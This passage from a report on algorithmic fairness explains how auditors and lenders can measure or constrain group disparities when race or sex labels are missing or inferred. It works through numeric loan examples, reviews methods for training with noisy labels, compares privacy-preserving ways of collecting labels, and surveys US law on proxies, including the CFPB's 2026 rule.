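Halving the margin takes four times as many people. For a small group, almost all the uncertainty comes from having so few of its members in the sample. If B is 3% of applicants, a sample of 400 contains only about 12 members of B, too few for the formula to be reliable. The auditor can use a proxy to find more. In the earlier example of a small group, B makes up 11% of South, so drawing more of the sample from South would include more members of B. The auditor would still need some people from North, and would have to weight the answers to restore the two areas' true proportions.

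A larger sample doesn't correct the bias that arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Zhu and colleagues raise this concern about voluntary disclosure, giving the example of YouTube, which asks its creators to provide demographic information. According to Elzayn and colleagues, Meta has asked its users about race through the survey company YouGov.

Suppose Lender 1 asks all its applicants which group they belong to, and half of the approved applicants answer but only a quarter of the refused ones do. Among respondents, the approval rate is 75% for B and 89% for A, so the gap appears to be 14 points instead of 20. The lender knows whom it approved, so it can correct this by counting each approved respondent twice and each refused respondent four times.

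Now suppose only 10% of the refused members of B answer, perhaps because they distrust the lender, while everyone else answers at the same rates as before. The apparent gap falls to 0.7 points. Weighting by decision raises it only to 1.3 points, because the refused people who answer no longer have the same group mix as those who don't. The lender can't detect the problem from the answers alone, because it doesn't know the group of anyone who doesn't answer. A much lower response rate in South, or among people with high BISG probabilities, would be a warning sign.

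An auditor can choose among these methods by asking which assumption is most credible and what data are available.

| Method | Main assumption | Data needed | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds (Kallus and colleagues) | Group shares for each proxy value are correct for the applicants | Decisions, proxies and group shares | The range is too wide to be useful, or true labels show different group shares |
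| Weighted and linear estimates (Elzayn and colleagues) | The two covariances have the same sign | Decisions and calibrated probabilities, plus some true labels to check the signs | The labelled sample shows opposite signs |
| BIRDiE (McCartan and colleagues) | Surname is unrelated to the outcome within each race and place | Decisions, surnames and addresses | The estimate changes when the auditor accounts for more specific origins |
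| Three weak proxies (Zhu and colleagues) | Guesses are better than chance, equally accurate and independent within each group | Decisions and three proxies | The proxies share inputs or make the same mistakes |
| Quantification | The classifier's error rates are correct for each decision | Decisions, inferred labels and measured error rates | Estimated shares fall below 0 or above 100% |
| Contextual models (Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues) | Average probabilities match the true group shares for each outcome | Local records with true labels and outcomes | The averages do not match in held-out records |
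| Sample of true labels | People who answer resemble those who don't, after weighting | Self-reported labels linked to decisions | Response rates differ sharply by decision, area or inferred group |

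## Training a fair model on inferred labels

An audit measures an organisation's decisions without changing them. An organisation can also use inferred labels when training a model, by requiring it to treat the inferred groups alike. Errors in the labels then affect the model's decisions.

Mehrotra and Celis (2021), in *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, warn that ignoring these errors can make a fair outcome unfair. Suppose a lender chooses 100 of 1,000 loan applicants for a cheaper loan. Group B has 300 of the applicants, group A has the rest, and scores are distributed alike in both groups. Taking the highest scores would give B about 30 places, which matches its share. The lender instead reserves 30 places for people labelled B and 70 for people labelled A, using a classifier that mislabels 40% of B and nobody in A. All 30 places reserved for B go to members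 of B. About 10 of the other 70 do too, because 120 of the 820 people labelled A belong to B. The rule therefore creates a disparity by giving B about 40 places.

### Correcting for random flips

*Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2021) corrects for group labels that are wrong at random. It assumes *flip noise*, in which each true label has a fixed probability of changing into another, and that probability depends only on the true label. The error rates form a matrix H, with one row for each true group and one column for each observed label. The method requires more than half of every group to have the correct label.

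In the loan example, a lender can use the area as the label, treating everyone in South as B and everyone in North as A. The matrix is then:

| True group | Labelled B | Labelled A |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each labelled group is a mixture of the true groups:

labelled B = 0.8 × true B + 0.2 × true A

labelled A = 0.2 × true B + 0.8 × true A

Solving these equations for the true groups is the same as multiplying the labelled counts by the inverse of the matrix:

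true B = (0.8 × labelled B − 0.2 × labelled A) / 0.6

true A = (0.8 × labelled A − 0.2 × labelled B) / 0.6

Under flip noise, the equations also hold when applied only to approved applicants. For two groups, they are equivalent to the quantification formula described earlier, so they recover Lender 1's true approval rates exactly, 60% for B and 80% for A.

Celis and colleagues build these corrected rates into training as *denoised constraints*. Training minimises prediction error while requiring the lowest corrected approval rate to be at least τ times the highest. Setting τ to 0.8 expresses the 80% rule. Lender 1's ratio is 60/80, or 0.75, so its policy would not be allowed. The method also works with more than two groups and with other measures, such as false positive rates.

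The researchers prove that, with enough data, the resulting model fits the training data at least as well as the best model that satisfies the true constraint, and that its true ratio falls only slightly short of τ. But the constants in the theorem are so large that, with the error rates above and an allowed slack of 0.1, the guarantee would be informative only with billions of records. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how the method performs.

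The correction also depends on accurate error rates. If the lender believed that labels based on area were correct for 75% of each group instead of 80%, it would estimate Lender 1's gap at 26 points instead of 20. With poorer labels, small errors in the counts cause larger errors in the rates because the divisor is smaller. It is 0.6 when 80% of each group has the correct label but only 0.1 when 55% does.

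In one experiment, Celis and colleagues used the Adult census data to predict who earned over $50,000. They randomly recorded 30% of women as men and 10% of men as women, then trained models on the altered data. The ratio in the table is the lower of the two groups' rates of high-income predictions divided by the higher.

| Training method | Accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 80% | 0.31 |
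| Noisy labels treated as true, τ = 0.9 | 76% | 0.68 |
| Denoised constraints, τ = 0.7 | 77% | 0.74 |
| Denoised constraints, τ = 0.9 | 76% | 0.85 |

The denoised constraints seem to help, but the evidence is weak. At τ = 0.9, the standard errors of the two ratios are 0.24 and 0.15, too large to establish that the ratios differ. Only 24% of people in the data earned over $50,000, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would also be right 76% of the time. The test also favoured the method, because the researchers created the flips and gave it the exact error rates.

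### When the errors follow the features

Lender 2 approves 60% of applicants in South and 80% in North, regardless of group. Its true approval rates are 64% for B and 76% for A, but the corrected rates are 46% and 84%. The corrected gap is 37.4 points instead of the true 12, as it was with the linear estimator and the quantification formula.

The matrix's error rates are exactly right for Lender 2, but the correction wrongly assumes that mislabelled people are a random sample of their group. The 140 members of A labelled B are those who live in South, where Lender 2 approves fewer people. Lender 2 approves 84 of them, but the correction assumes that they have the same approval rate as the rest of A and counts about 117. That leaves only 111 of South's 228 approvals for the 240 members of B there, an approval rate of 46%.

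Lender 2's true ratio is 64/76, or 0.84, which satisfies the 80% rule, but its corrected ratio is 0.55. If it trained a model under this constraint, it would have to raise the approval rate in South from 60% to 71% while keeping North at 80% for the corrected ratio to pass. This would narrow the true gap further than the rule requires and might make the model less accurate.

Celis and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave to future work cases in which the noise "also depends on other features", such as inferred labels. They add that their framework can still be used in those cases if the error rates are known, though methods that account for how the labels were predicted might do better. The problem can be more serious than this suggests, since knowing the error rates exactly did not prevent an error of 25 points for Lender 2. They also mention BISG as a possible source of error rates,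 although BISG's errors depend on where people live.

An inferred label can satisfy the assumption if, within each group, the features used to infer the label are independent of those used to make the decision. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has the phone plan from the earlier example, which 80% of B and 20% of A have regardless of area. With area as the label, the correction gives the correct approval rates, 20% for B and 80% for A. A lender could therefore reserve some features for inferring the label and keep them out of the model. But the reserved features would also have to be independent of the model's inputs within each group, and an address, for example, is usually related to income.

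### Parity for the likeliest label

Under flip noise, the gap between two labelled groups is a fixed fraction of the gap between the true groups, so closing one closes the other. An organisation that wanted exactly equal approval rates would therefore not need the correction. With inferred labels, closing the gap between the labelled groups may not close the gap between the true groups.

Generali Lince and colleagues (2026) prove that parity between groups defined by each person's most likely label does not imply parity between the true groups. They suspect the result is already known informally but could not find a precise reference. Their counterexample has two groups of equal size and one feature, which is also the outcome the model predicts. The feature's values are spread evenly within each range below.

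| Value of the feature | Share of first group | Share of second group | Likeliest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 80% | 0% | First |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0% | 60% | Second |
| 0.75 to 1 | 20% | 40% | Second |

The model adds 0.3 to values up to 0.5 and subtracts 0.2 from higher ones, which gives both inferred groups the same distribution with the least loss of accuracy. The predictions in each inferred group are then spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8. A lender that approved everyone with a prediction above 0.55 would approve half of each inferred group, but 60% of the true first group and 40% of the true second group.

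In a second counterexample, an organisation fits a fair rule with true labels and then applies it to new people with inferred ones. The first group's values run evenly from 0 to 1 and the second group's from 0.5 to 1. The rule rescales each group's values differently so that half of each group passes a cutoff of 0.625. With inferred labels, everyone above 0.5 is assigned to the second group, and only 25% of the first group passes the same cutoff, while 50% of the second still does.

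Training can create this problem even if it was absent at the start. Take the lender that refuses everyone with the phone plan, and suppose it now requires equal approval rates in the two areas. It can comply by making exceptions for people with the plan who live in South:

| Applicants | Members of B | Members of A | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, no plan | 12 | 448 | 100% |
| North, plan | 48 | 112 | 0% |
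| South, no plan | 48 | 112 | 100% |
| South, plan | 192 | 28 | 55% |

Both areas now have an approval rate of 74%, so the lender would find no gap using area as the label, with or without the correction. The true approval rates are 55% for B and 82% for A. The constraint has reduced the gap from 60 points to 27, but it has also made the decision depend on the feature that produces the label, so the lender can no longer use the label to detect the remaining gap.

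The lender can avoid this by using the probability of belonging to B given everything the model receives. Those probabilities are 3%, 30%, 30% and 87% in the four rows of the table. The weighted estimator then gives the true gap of 27 points, but the lender needs a labelled sample to learn the probabilities.

The method Generali Lince and colleagues propose uses such probabilities instead of a single label for each person. In their simulated data, it made the two groups' predictions similar, while the method that used each person's most likely label left much of the original gap.

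### What other methods assume

Several other methods try to train or adjust a model with imperfect labels. Celis and colleagues describe one by Lamy and colleagues (2019). It also assumes that labels flip at random, but it keeps the fairness constraint on the noisy labels and tightens the tolerance. With area as the label, the gap between the labelled groups would be 0.535 times the true gap, so a lender willing to accept a true gap of 5 points would allow only 2.7 points between the areas. The method handles only two groups, and it would give misleading results for Lender 2 for the same reason as before.

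Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2020) studied how noisy group labels affect Hardt and colleagues' method, which adjusts a trained model's decisions separately for each group. Their target was *equalized odds*, which is stricter than equal opportunity because it requires equal approval rates across groups both among people who would repay and among people who would default. According to Celis and colleagues, the analysis allows for errors in the labels used to fit the adjustment but assumes correct labels for the people later assessed. An organisation that has to infer group labels usually doesn't have correct ones for those people either.

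Wang and colleagues (2020) make a weaker assumption about the form of the errors. *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) describes one version of Wang and colleagues' method as needing a limit on the total variation distance, a measure of how far the noisy groups differ from the true ones. The model then has to be fair for every possible group within that limit. This covers errors that depend on the features, but it can be very hard to satisfy. A distance of 0.2 allows a true approval rate to be up to 20 percentage points above or below the measured one, so a lender could guarantee a small gap between groups only with a model such as one that approves almost everyone.

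A second version uses the probability that each person belongs to each group. Celis and colleagues tested it on the Adult data with sex as the group label, and the resulting model was 70% accurate, less than a model that predicts a low income for everyone. They also note that Wang and colleagues prove guarantees for a theoretical algorithm but use a different one in practice, which lacks those guarantees.

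Mehrotra and Celis also use individual probabilities, for the problem of choosing a fixed number of people. Their method picks the set with the highest total score, subject to limits on the expected number from each group:

lower limit ≤ Σ_i q_i · x_i ≤ upper limit

Here x_i is 1 if the organisation selects person i and 0 otherwise, and q_i is the probability that the person belongs to the group. This probability must account for the score as well as the other features. Suppose the lender picks the 50 highest scorers in South. Since 63% of people in South belong to B, it would expect about 32 of the 50 to be in B. But if members of A score much higher than members of B, all 50 could belong to A. Fixed error rates for each group would not account for this. Neither would BISG probabilities, unless the score were unrelated to race among people with the same name and address.

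They prove that the method is unlikely to miss its limits by much if the probabilities are correct and each person's group is independent of everyone else's. For two groups and 99% confidence, the theorem allows an error of up to 285 people in a selection of 1,000, or about 900 in 10,000. These are worst-case bounds, and typical errors should be much smaller, but the guarantee is of little use for a shortlist of 20 candidates.

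Bharti, Yi and Sulam, in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, object that many of these assumptions cannot be tested without data on both group and outcome. They assume instead that the organisation has two datasets, one with features and groups and one with features and outcomes. From these they calculate the largest equalized-odds gap that the true groups could have, then adjust the model's decisions to make that worst case as small as possible. Their method requires this condition for each inferred group i and outcome j:

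U_i / r_ij ≤ approval rate ≤ 1 − U_i / r_ij

U_i is the share of all applicants wrongly labelled i, and r_ij is the share who are labelled i and have outcome j. An organisation can check the condition, but a weak proxy will often fail it. With area as the label, 14% of applicants are wrongly labelled B. In the earlier example where 62 of South's 380 applicants default, 31.8% of all applicants live in South and would repay. The lender would have to approve between 44% and 56% of these people to meet the condition, so the method would not work for a lender that approved a large majority of them.

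The limit on the true gap is more useful when the inferred labels are more accurate. Suppose 1% of applicants are wrongly labelled A and 1% are wrongly labelled B. Suppose also that applicants who are labelled A and would repay make up 25% of all applicants, and that the same is true for B. If the lender approves equal shares of those who would repay in the two inferred groups, the approval rates for those who would repay in the two true groups can differ by at most 0.01 / 0.25 + 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

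Treating the inferred groups equally minimizes the worst-case gap when the two kinds of labeling error are equally common. Bharti and colleagues give the inferred groups different rates when one kind is more common. In a simulation where the label was wrong for 4% of people, all in the same direction, equal treatment produced a larger worst-case gap in false positive rates than no correction at all.

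The researchers also tested the method on chest X-rays, with a sex classifier that was wrong for 2.3% of images. The largest possible gap in true positive rates fell from about 10 percentage points to 6. But the ordinary correction, which treated the inferred labels as true, left a smaller actual gap than their method did. The researchers say that a developer without true labels could not have known this. Their method is therefore better suited to an organisation that has to guarantee a maximum gap than to one that wants the smallest likely gap.

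### Training without any group label

Some methods use no group label, inferred or real. They give more weight to people for whom the model makes large errors, in the hope that these include the members of a disadvantaged group. *Distributionally robust optimisation* does this by minimising the error on the worst-served set of people above a chosen size. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues point out in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* that this set may consist largely of outliers, such as people whose outcomes were recorded wrongly.

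Their alternative, *adversarial reweighting*, looks for errors that follow a pattern. A second model, the adversary, receives each person's features and recorded outcome and learns where the main model, the learner, makes large errors. It gives person i the weight:

weight_i = 1 + n · f_i / Σ_k f_k

Here n is the number of people and f_i is the adversary's score for person i, from 0 to 1. Adding 1 keeps every person's weight above zero. The learner then trains on the weighted data, and training alternates between the two models. In the experiments, most weights were close to either 1 or 4. A simple adversary can find only broad patterns, so it is less likely to single out a few outliers. Lahoti and colleagues found that a linear adversary worked best on their small datasets.

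The method relies on the same correlations that make blinding ineffective. If group membership is related to postcode and outcome, the adversary can find a region of the data where the model performs badly for one group, without being given group labels. Lahoti and colleagues report that their method raised the AUC for the worst-served group by more than distributionally robust optimisation did on data about income, law school admissions and reoffending.

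But both methods aim to improve predictions for the group whose predictions are worst, not to equalize approval rates. In the loan example where 20% of B and 10% of A default, the blinded model predicts a risk of 16.3% in South and 11.0% in North. Its largest errors are for people who default, so an adversary would probably give them more weight. If each of them counted four times, the predictions would rise to 44% and 33%, and the gap between the groups' average predictions would double from 3.2 points to 6.5. The order of the applicants, and therefore the AUC, would stay the same.

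A model that fits biased records better also reproduces more of their bias. Lahoti and colleagues found that their method, like earlier ones, performed worse when the recorded outcomes were noisy.

### Tests with noisy labels

Ghosh and colleagues compared 14 classifiers on four datasets. They used sex as the protected attribute and added varying amounts of artificial noise to its label. Two of the classifiers had no fairness constraint, seven assumed the sex labels were correct, three allowed for noise in them and two did not use them. The comparison did not include Celis and colleagues' method.

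Four methods performed consistently well: two of the seven that assumed correct labels, one of the three that allowed for noise, and one of the two that used no labels. The best method depended on the dataset. One method without labels achieved equal odds for men and women under various conditions, so labels are not always necessary, but this result does not show when an organisation can do without them.

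Ghosh and colleagues used a lenient measure of fairness. They averaged the difference in true positive rates and the difference in false positive rates, so differences in opposite directions can cancel. If a model's approval rate was 10 percentage points lower for women than for men among people who would repay, and 10 points higher among people who would default, the model would score zero, which counts as perfectly fair.

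Randomly flipping group labels also does not show how a method would perform on inferred labels. When flips are random, a method that closes the gap between the noisy groups also closes the gap between the true groups, so even a method that ignores the noise can do well. A better test would use labels that a classifier inferred from names, addresses or the model's own inputs, and measure the result with true labels.

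Random errors can still do great damage in practice. Shkabrii and colleagues tested FAIRSPLIT, their 2026 method for moving group information out of the representation a classifier uses, on photographs of celebrities. The classifier predicted whether someone had labelled each celebrity attractive, and sex was the protected attribute. The researchers either removed some of the sex labels used in training or flipped them at random. Without fairness training, the rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by 52.8 points.

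| Share of labels affected | Gap with labels missing (points) | Gap with labels flipped (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| 10% | 21.8 | 28.3 |
| 30% | 28.0 | 53.1 |
| 50% | 36.7 | 54.0 |

Flipping 30% of the labels erased the whole improvement, whereas removing 30% left most of it. This is probably because FAIRSPLIT weighs fairness against accuracy, and flipped labels weaken its fairness penalty. Flipping a share p of the labels multiplies the measured covariance with the group by 1 − 2p. FAIRSPLIT penalises a squared measure of this kind, so its penalty would fall to 64% of its original strength with 10% of labels flipped and to 16% with 30% flipped. The researchers kept all settings unchanged, so a stronger penalty might recover some of the improvement.

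The comparison suggests that leaving a doubtful label blank is better than guessing, but the researchers chose at random which labels would be missing. An organisation that dropped everyone whose inferred label was uncertain would keep an unrepresentative sample, as Chen and colleagues found when they kept only the mortgage applicants whose race they could infer with confidence.

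## Choosing whether to collect the label, infer it or stay blind

An organisation without group labels can collect them, infer them or carry on without them. What it loses by carrying on depends partly on its features. In the loan example, each extra proxy makes a blinded model reproduce more of a difference between the groups, but it also helps an auditor who uses the weighted estimator to find more of Lender 1's gap in approval rates:

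| Features | Difference a blinded model reproduces, out of 10 points | Gap the auditor finds, out of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Address and phone plan | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| All three | 6.4 | 12.8 |

This is the trade-off that Cheng and colleagues describe: weak proxies limit both hidden use of the group and audits.

Weak proxies are reassuring only if a model makes the decisions from recorded features alone. If Lender 1's gap comes from loan officers who meet the applicants, the officers can treat groups differently based on what they see, and weak proxies only make the gap harder to find.

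Collecting the label removes the trade-off. An auditor with true labels finds the full 20-point gap even if the features reveal little about the group, and a model that never receives the labels can't use group membership any more than it could before. The objections to collecting the label are therefore mostly about who else might use it and whether an organisation should classify people at all.

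### The case for holding no label

If an organisation never creates a group label, nobody can leak or misuse it. According to *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023), Congress had a similar concern when it passed the Privacy Act of 1974, soon after the Watergate scandal. The Act was meant to prevent a central federal database of citizens. It allows US agencies to collect only personal information that is relevant and necessary to their work, a principle called *data minimisation*.

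A second argument is that people can't discriminate on information they don't have. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), US lenders generally may not ask applicants about race or sex. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2003) recommended keeping this ban for non-mortgage credit because they believed it reduced discrimination more than collecting the data would. Many consumer groups disagreed, arguing that records would make it easier to check whether lenders obeyed the law, and many wanted collection to be mandatory. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003) kept the ban.

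The staff's claim is hard to test because the ban also removes the labels researchers would need to measure discrimination. The claim is more plausible for online applications than for those made in person.

Others object on principle. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a federal rule on lending, warns that a lender that measures outcomes by group to avoid liability may start to balance those outcomes, and so treat people differently because of their race. Opponents of the rule replied that the CFPB had given no example of a lender doing this. They also pointed out that a lender can approve one applicant without refusing another, unlike a university with limited places.

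A different objection is that racial categories are not simple facts to be recorded. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, recalls the case of Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant who applied for US citizenship when the law restricted it to white people and people of African descent. The question before the Supreme Court mentioned his caste, ancestry, religion and birthplace, and the Court decided that he was not white. The article argues that features now called proxies for race have long helped to define race itself, and that developers who choose which features count as proxies are taking over a role that once belonged to judges. This argument counts against treating a label, especially an inferred one, as a neutral measurement. It doesn't imply that organisations should stay blind, and the article is critical of colour-blind law.

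### The case for collecting the label and keeping it apart

Supporters of collecting the label accept the privacy risk but think an organisation can control it by limiting access. Gupta and colleagues write that data minimisation "should not function as a license for blindness to disparities". They recommend making it easier for US agencies to collect labels to measure disparities, while letting only the team that does the measuring see them.

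A lender could store the labels in a separate database under random reference numbers and join them to its decisions only after making those decisions. The team that develops the model may also need access, because most methods for weakening proxies require labels. The lender therefore has to separate model development from individual decisions and prevent labels from passing between them in training data or informal conversations.

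US mortgages provide the longest test of large-scale collection. Lenders must record applicants' race, and the government publishes data on individual loans. In 2018, when the CFPB was considering how much to publish, some lenders' representatives warned that outsiders could identify borrowers. Consumer groups replied that loan-level data had long been public without any evidence of harm to borrowers. The CFPB concluded that the benefits justified the risk, and recommended altering some of the data before publication to make borrowers harder to identify. The record is encouraging but weak evidence of safety, because victims of fraud or harassment could rarely trace the harm to one dataset.

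Collection also often has to be repeated. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* points out that checks on a system already in use often require new demographic data. An organisation that asks only once will end up testing its system on data from past customers.

### What missing labels have cost US agencies

Gupta and colleagues treat the US government as a fifty-year experiment in data minimisation. In 2021, President Biden ordered federal agencies to check whether their programmes served racial and other groups equally. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but the agencies' responses show that they struggled to comply.

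Of 25 agencies that published plans, 21 named missing demographic data as an obstacle. Eight committed to changing their forms, four proposed linking their records to existing data on race, two planned surveys and one was inferring race. Thirteen had only partial or vague plans.

The researchers also examined ten agencies that handle large numbers of claims. None systematically collected demographic data and linked it to how its programmes performed. Legal barriers prevented four from collecting the data for some or all of their programmes, and a fifth, the patent office, had no clear authority to ask for it. Three collected data too inconsistent to be reliable. The other two, which run Social Security and Medicare, got their data on race mainly by linking records.

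Some of the gaps made it impossible to measure a disparity. The housing department, for example, had demographic data on people who received its disaster grants but not on people who were refused, so nobody could compare approval rates between demographic groups.

People who left the question unanswered were sometimes classified anyway. Until the early 2020s, if food stamp applicants did not state their race, officials recorded it by looking at them. Staff did the same for some farm programmes, although the agriculture department had banned the practice in 2011. Gupta and colleagues describe visual observation as almost universally discredited. It is less accurate than self-report and less private than leaving the field blank.

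Privacy law was only one of the causes. Agencies also had old computer systems and too few specialists. Some agencies, or the companies that would have to supply the data, feared that finding a disparity could lead to lawsuits or bad publicity. In a 2018 survey of 79 federal respondents, 47 said that statutes prevented them from linking data, but 66 blamed other regulations and policies.

The study does not show how much harm the gaps caused, because it counts missing data rather than undetected disparities. The tax agency's case gives some idea of that harm. The agency told investigators that it would need a change in the law to link its records to the census. Elzayn and colleagues found the racial gap in its audits decades after the Privacy Act, by inferring race.

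The public comments on President Biden's order also supported collection. Gupta and colleagues read all 531 and found almost universal calls for more data, with few privacy objections. But respondents to a government consultation on racial equity are unlikely to be typical of the people who would have to answer the question. Treasury officials worried that asking taxpayers about race would make some less willing to comply with tax law.

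### The case for inferring totals

An organisation can infer the label for almost everyone whose name and address it already has, without asking them and at little cost. The Treasury preferred inference partly because it did not require the agency to share records on a large scale, which would have meant a long legal review.

An organisation that wants only totals can also limit what it keeps. The weighted estimator uses only the sum of the probabilities for approved applicants and the sum for refused applicants. Once the auditor has these sums, the organisation can delete each person's probability, and no employee needs to see a list of applicants marked as Black or White.

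Apart from the errors described earlier, the main drawback of inferring the label is that people cannot refuse. BISG assigns a probability even to someone who deliberately left the race question blank. Deleting the probability afterwards limits misuse, but the person still has not consented.

### Four ways to limit access

*Voluntary self-report* is the simplest way to obtain true labels. Gupta and colleagues note that it reassures people their answer will not affect their eligibility. A mandatory question avoids the bias that arises when some applicants don't answer, but may discourage people from applying. With a survey of a random sample, fewer people have to answer and the organisation can use more specific categories, but it costs more.

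A *trusted third party* can hold the labels so that the decision-maker never sees them. Veale and Binns proposed this in 2017 in *Fairer machine learning in the real world*. The decision-maker sends its decisions to the third party, which matches them to the labels and returns only the disparity. In a similar arrangement within the US government, the Census Bureau has given the Treasury tables of pandemic relief payments by race under a limited data-sharing agreement. A proposed National Secure Data Service would link agencies' records temporarily, for statistical purposes only, instead of building one large database.

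The third party still holds a list of individual labels, which someone could steal or a future government could demand. Linking records also creates errors when names or addresses don't match, and the people it fails to match may differ from the rest.

*Encrypted checks* avoid creating that list. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which each person splits the label into two coded pieces and gives one to the company and the other to a regulator. Neither piece reveals anything on its own, but the two organisations can jointly calculate totals from them.

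In a simplified version, members of B have the label 1, members of A have the label 0, and both organisations keep only the remainder after dividing by 10,000. One applicant from B sends a random number, 7,312, to the lender and 2,689 to the regulator. These add up to 10,001, which leaves a remainder of 1. An applicant from A sends 4,050 and 5,950, which add up to 10,000 and leave a remainder of 0. If the lender approves both, it adds its two numbers to get 11,362 and the regulator adds its two to get 8,639. The total is 20,001, which leaves a remainder of 1, so one of the two approved applicants belongs to B.

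For the 740 people Lender 1 approves, the remainder would be 180. The same calculation for all 1,000 applicants would give 300, so the approval rate for B is 60%. Kilbertus and colleagues use more elaborate calculations of this kind to train a model under a fairness constraint and to let a regulator verify that the company uses that model.

The method doesn't protect people if the lender and the regulator combine their lists. It also doesn't make anyone more likely to answer or to answer truthfully. Exact totals can still reveal a person's group. If 740 people include 180 members of B, and the count of B members drops to 179 after one person is removed, that person belongs to B.

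*Added noise* protects against this last problem. Under *differential privacy*, the auditor randomly alters each total so that it would be almost as likely whether or not any one person was in the data:

P(result | person included) ≤ e^ε × P(result | person left out)

The same limit applies with the two cases reversed. A smaller ε gives more privacy. For a simple count, a common method adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε. If only the number of approved members of B needs protecting, the typical error in B's approval rate is:

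| ε | Noise in the count | Error if B has 300 members | Error if B has 30 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 people | 0.5 points | 4.7 points |
| 0.1 | 14 people | 4.7 points | 47 points |

The same level of privacy therefore reduces accuracy most for the groups with the fewest members. Partnership on AI's *A Sociotechnical Examination of Differentially Private Federated Statistics*, which covers systems that collect such totals from people's own devices, recommends that specialists in social inequality help decide how to balance privacy and accuracy for different groups.

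Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta built a system to make the audience that saw a housing advert more like the audience eligible to see it. The system used BISG to estimate the racial mix of each audience and added noise to the totals. The noise concealed individuals but did not correct BISG's errors. Averaging over many people tends to cancel out the noise, but it does not remove any consistent bias in BISG's estimates.

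A lender can instead collect people's own answers with noise added. In *randomised response*, a survey technique from the 1960s, each person answers according to a private random draw. For example, everyone might give their true group with a probability of 75% and the other group with a probability of 25%. No single answer then proves which group a person belongs to, but the errors are true flip noise, unrelated to the decision, so the correction that failed for inferred labels is valid. For Lender 1's 1,000 applicants, the estimated gap would be right on average, but the random answers alone would create a margin of error of about 11 points either way. With 16,000 applicants, the margin would be about 3 points.

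| Method | Accuracy | Privacy | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-report | Good, unless the people who refuse to answer differ from the rest | Depends on how well the organisation restricts access | People can refuse |
| Trusted third party | As good as its labels, apart from failed matches | The decision-maker sees only totals, but someone holds a list | Depends on whether people agreed to this use |
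| Encrypted checks | The same as self-report | Nobody holds a readable list, unless the parties collude | People can refuse |
| Inference with noise | Keeps the errors of inference and adds random ones | Published totals reveal little about anyone | Usually none |

### Whether a decision may rest on a proxy

The law treats the use of proxies in decisions separately from the use of labels in audits. For decisions, recent US federal rules focus mainly on what an organisation intended, while several states also consider the effect.

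In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB's 2026 rule, in force since 21 July, applies this policy to credit by removing the "effects test", Regulation B's term for disparate impact. A neutral criterion now breaks the rule only if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic.

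The CFPB's main argument is that the wording of ECOA does not support disparate-impact liability. The Supreme Court has found such liability in employment and housing laws that contain phrases about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect", but ECOA has no such phrase. Opponents cited decades of agreement among regulators and a 1976 Senate report, according to which courts were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB replied that the text matters more than the report, and that the appeal courts that had accepted disparate impact under ECOA had barely discussed the text. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal came from individuals, and a majority opposed it.

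The change has a large effect on blinded models, because they usually pick up proxies without anyone intending it, and this typical case of redundant encoding now falls outside ECOA. Opponents warned that intent would be especially hard to prove for automated models. The CFPB answered that proxies adopted as a pretext remain unlawful, and that disparate-impact liability could discourage lenders from using AI to expand access to credit.

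The rule may not last. Four organisations, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, challenged it in court in May 2026. According to the Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal. Mortgage lenders remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015. State laws may also apply to lenders of all kinds.

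The intention test also restricts attempts to help a disadvantaged group. In July 2025 the Justice Department issued guidance for organisations with federal funding. One of its examples of an unlawful proxy is recruiting from particular areas, if the organisation chose them mainly for their racial mix. The guidance is not binding, but a lender that gave extra weight to South to approve more members of B could face the same objection under the CFPB's rule. A lender whose training method learned to favour people who resemble B could face it too, although no court has settled whether equalising outcomes in training counts as intending to advantage a group.

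Illinois and California have taken the opposite approach on employment. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. The ban on ZIP codes is easy to understand but narrow, because an employer's other data may reveal race just as well, as Gillis found with mortgage data.

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected one. They prohibit automated systems and selection criteria, including proxies, only when they discriminate, and they allow the employer to present a defence. Whether the employer tested for bias can count as evidence in the case. This gives employers a reason to obtain labels, whereas the federal credit rule gives lenders no such reason.

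Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York also expect companies to look for unfair effects. A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 of 2024 tells insurers not to use such data unless they can show that the data does not act as a proxy that produces unfair discrimination.

None of these rules sets a threshold for how strong a correlation must be to make a feature a proxy. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* finds that US courts are inconsistent too. They have described location and ancestry as proxies for race, but have declined to treat some hairstyles and pending criminal charges the same way, despite their strong links to race. An organisation can therefore use a classifier's AUC to flag a feature, but can't tell from it whether a court would object.

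### Whether an auditor may hold or infer the label

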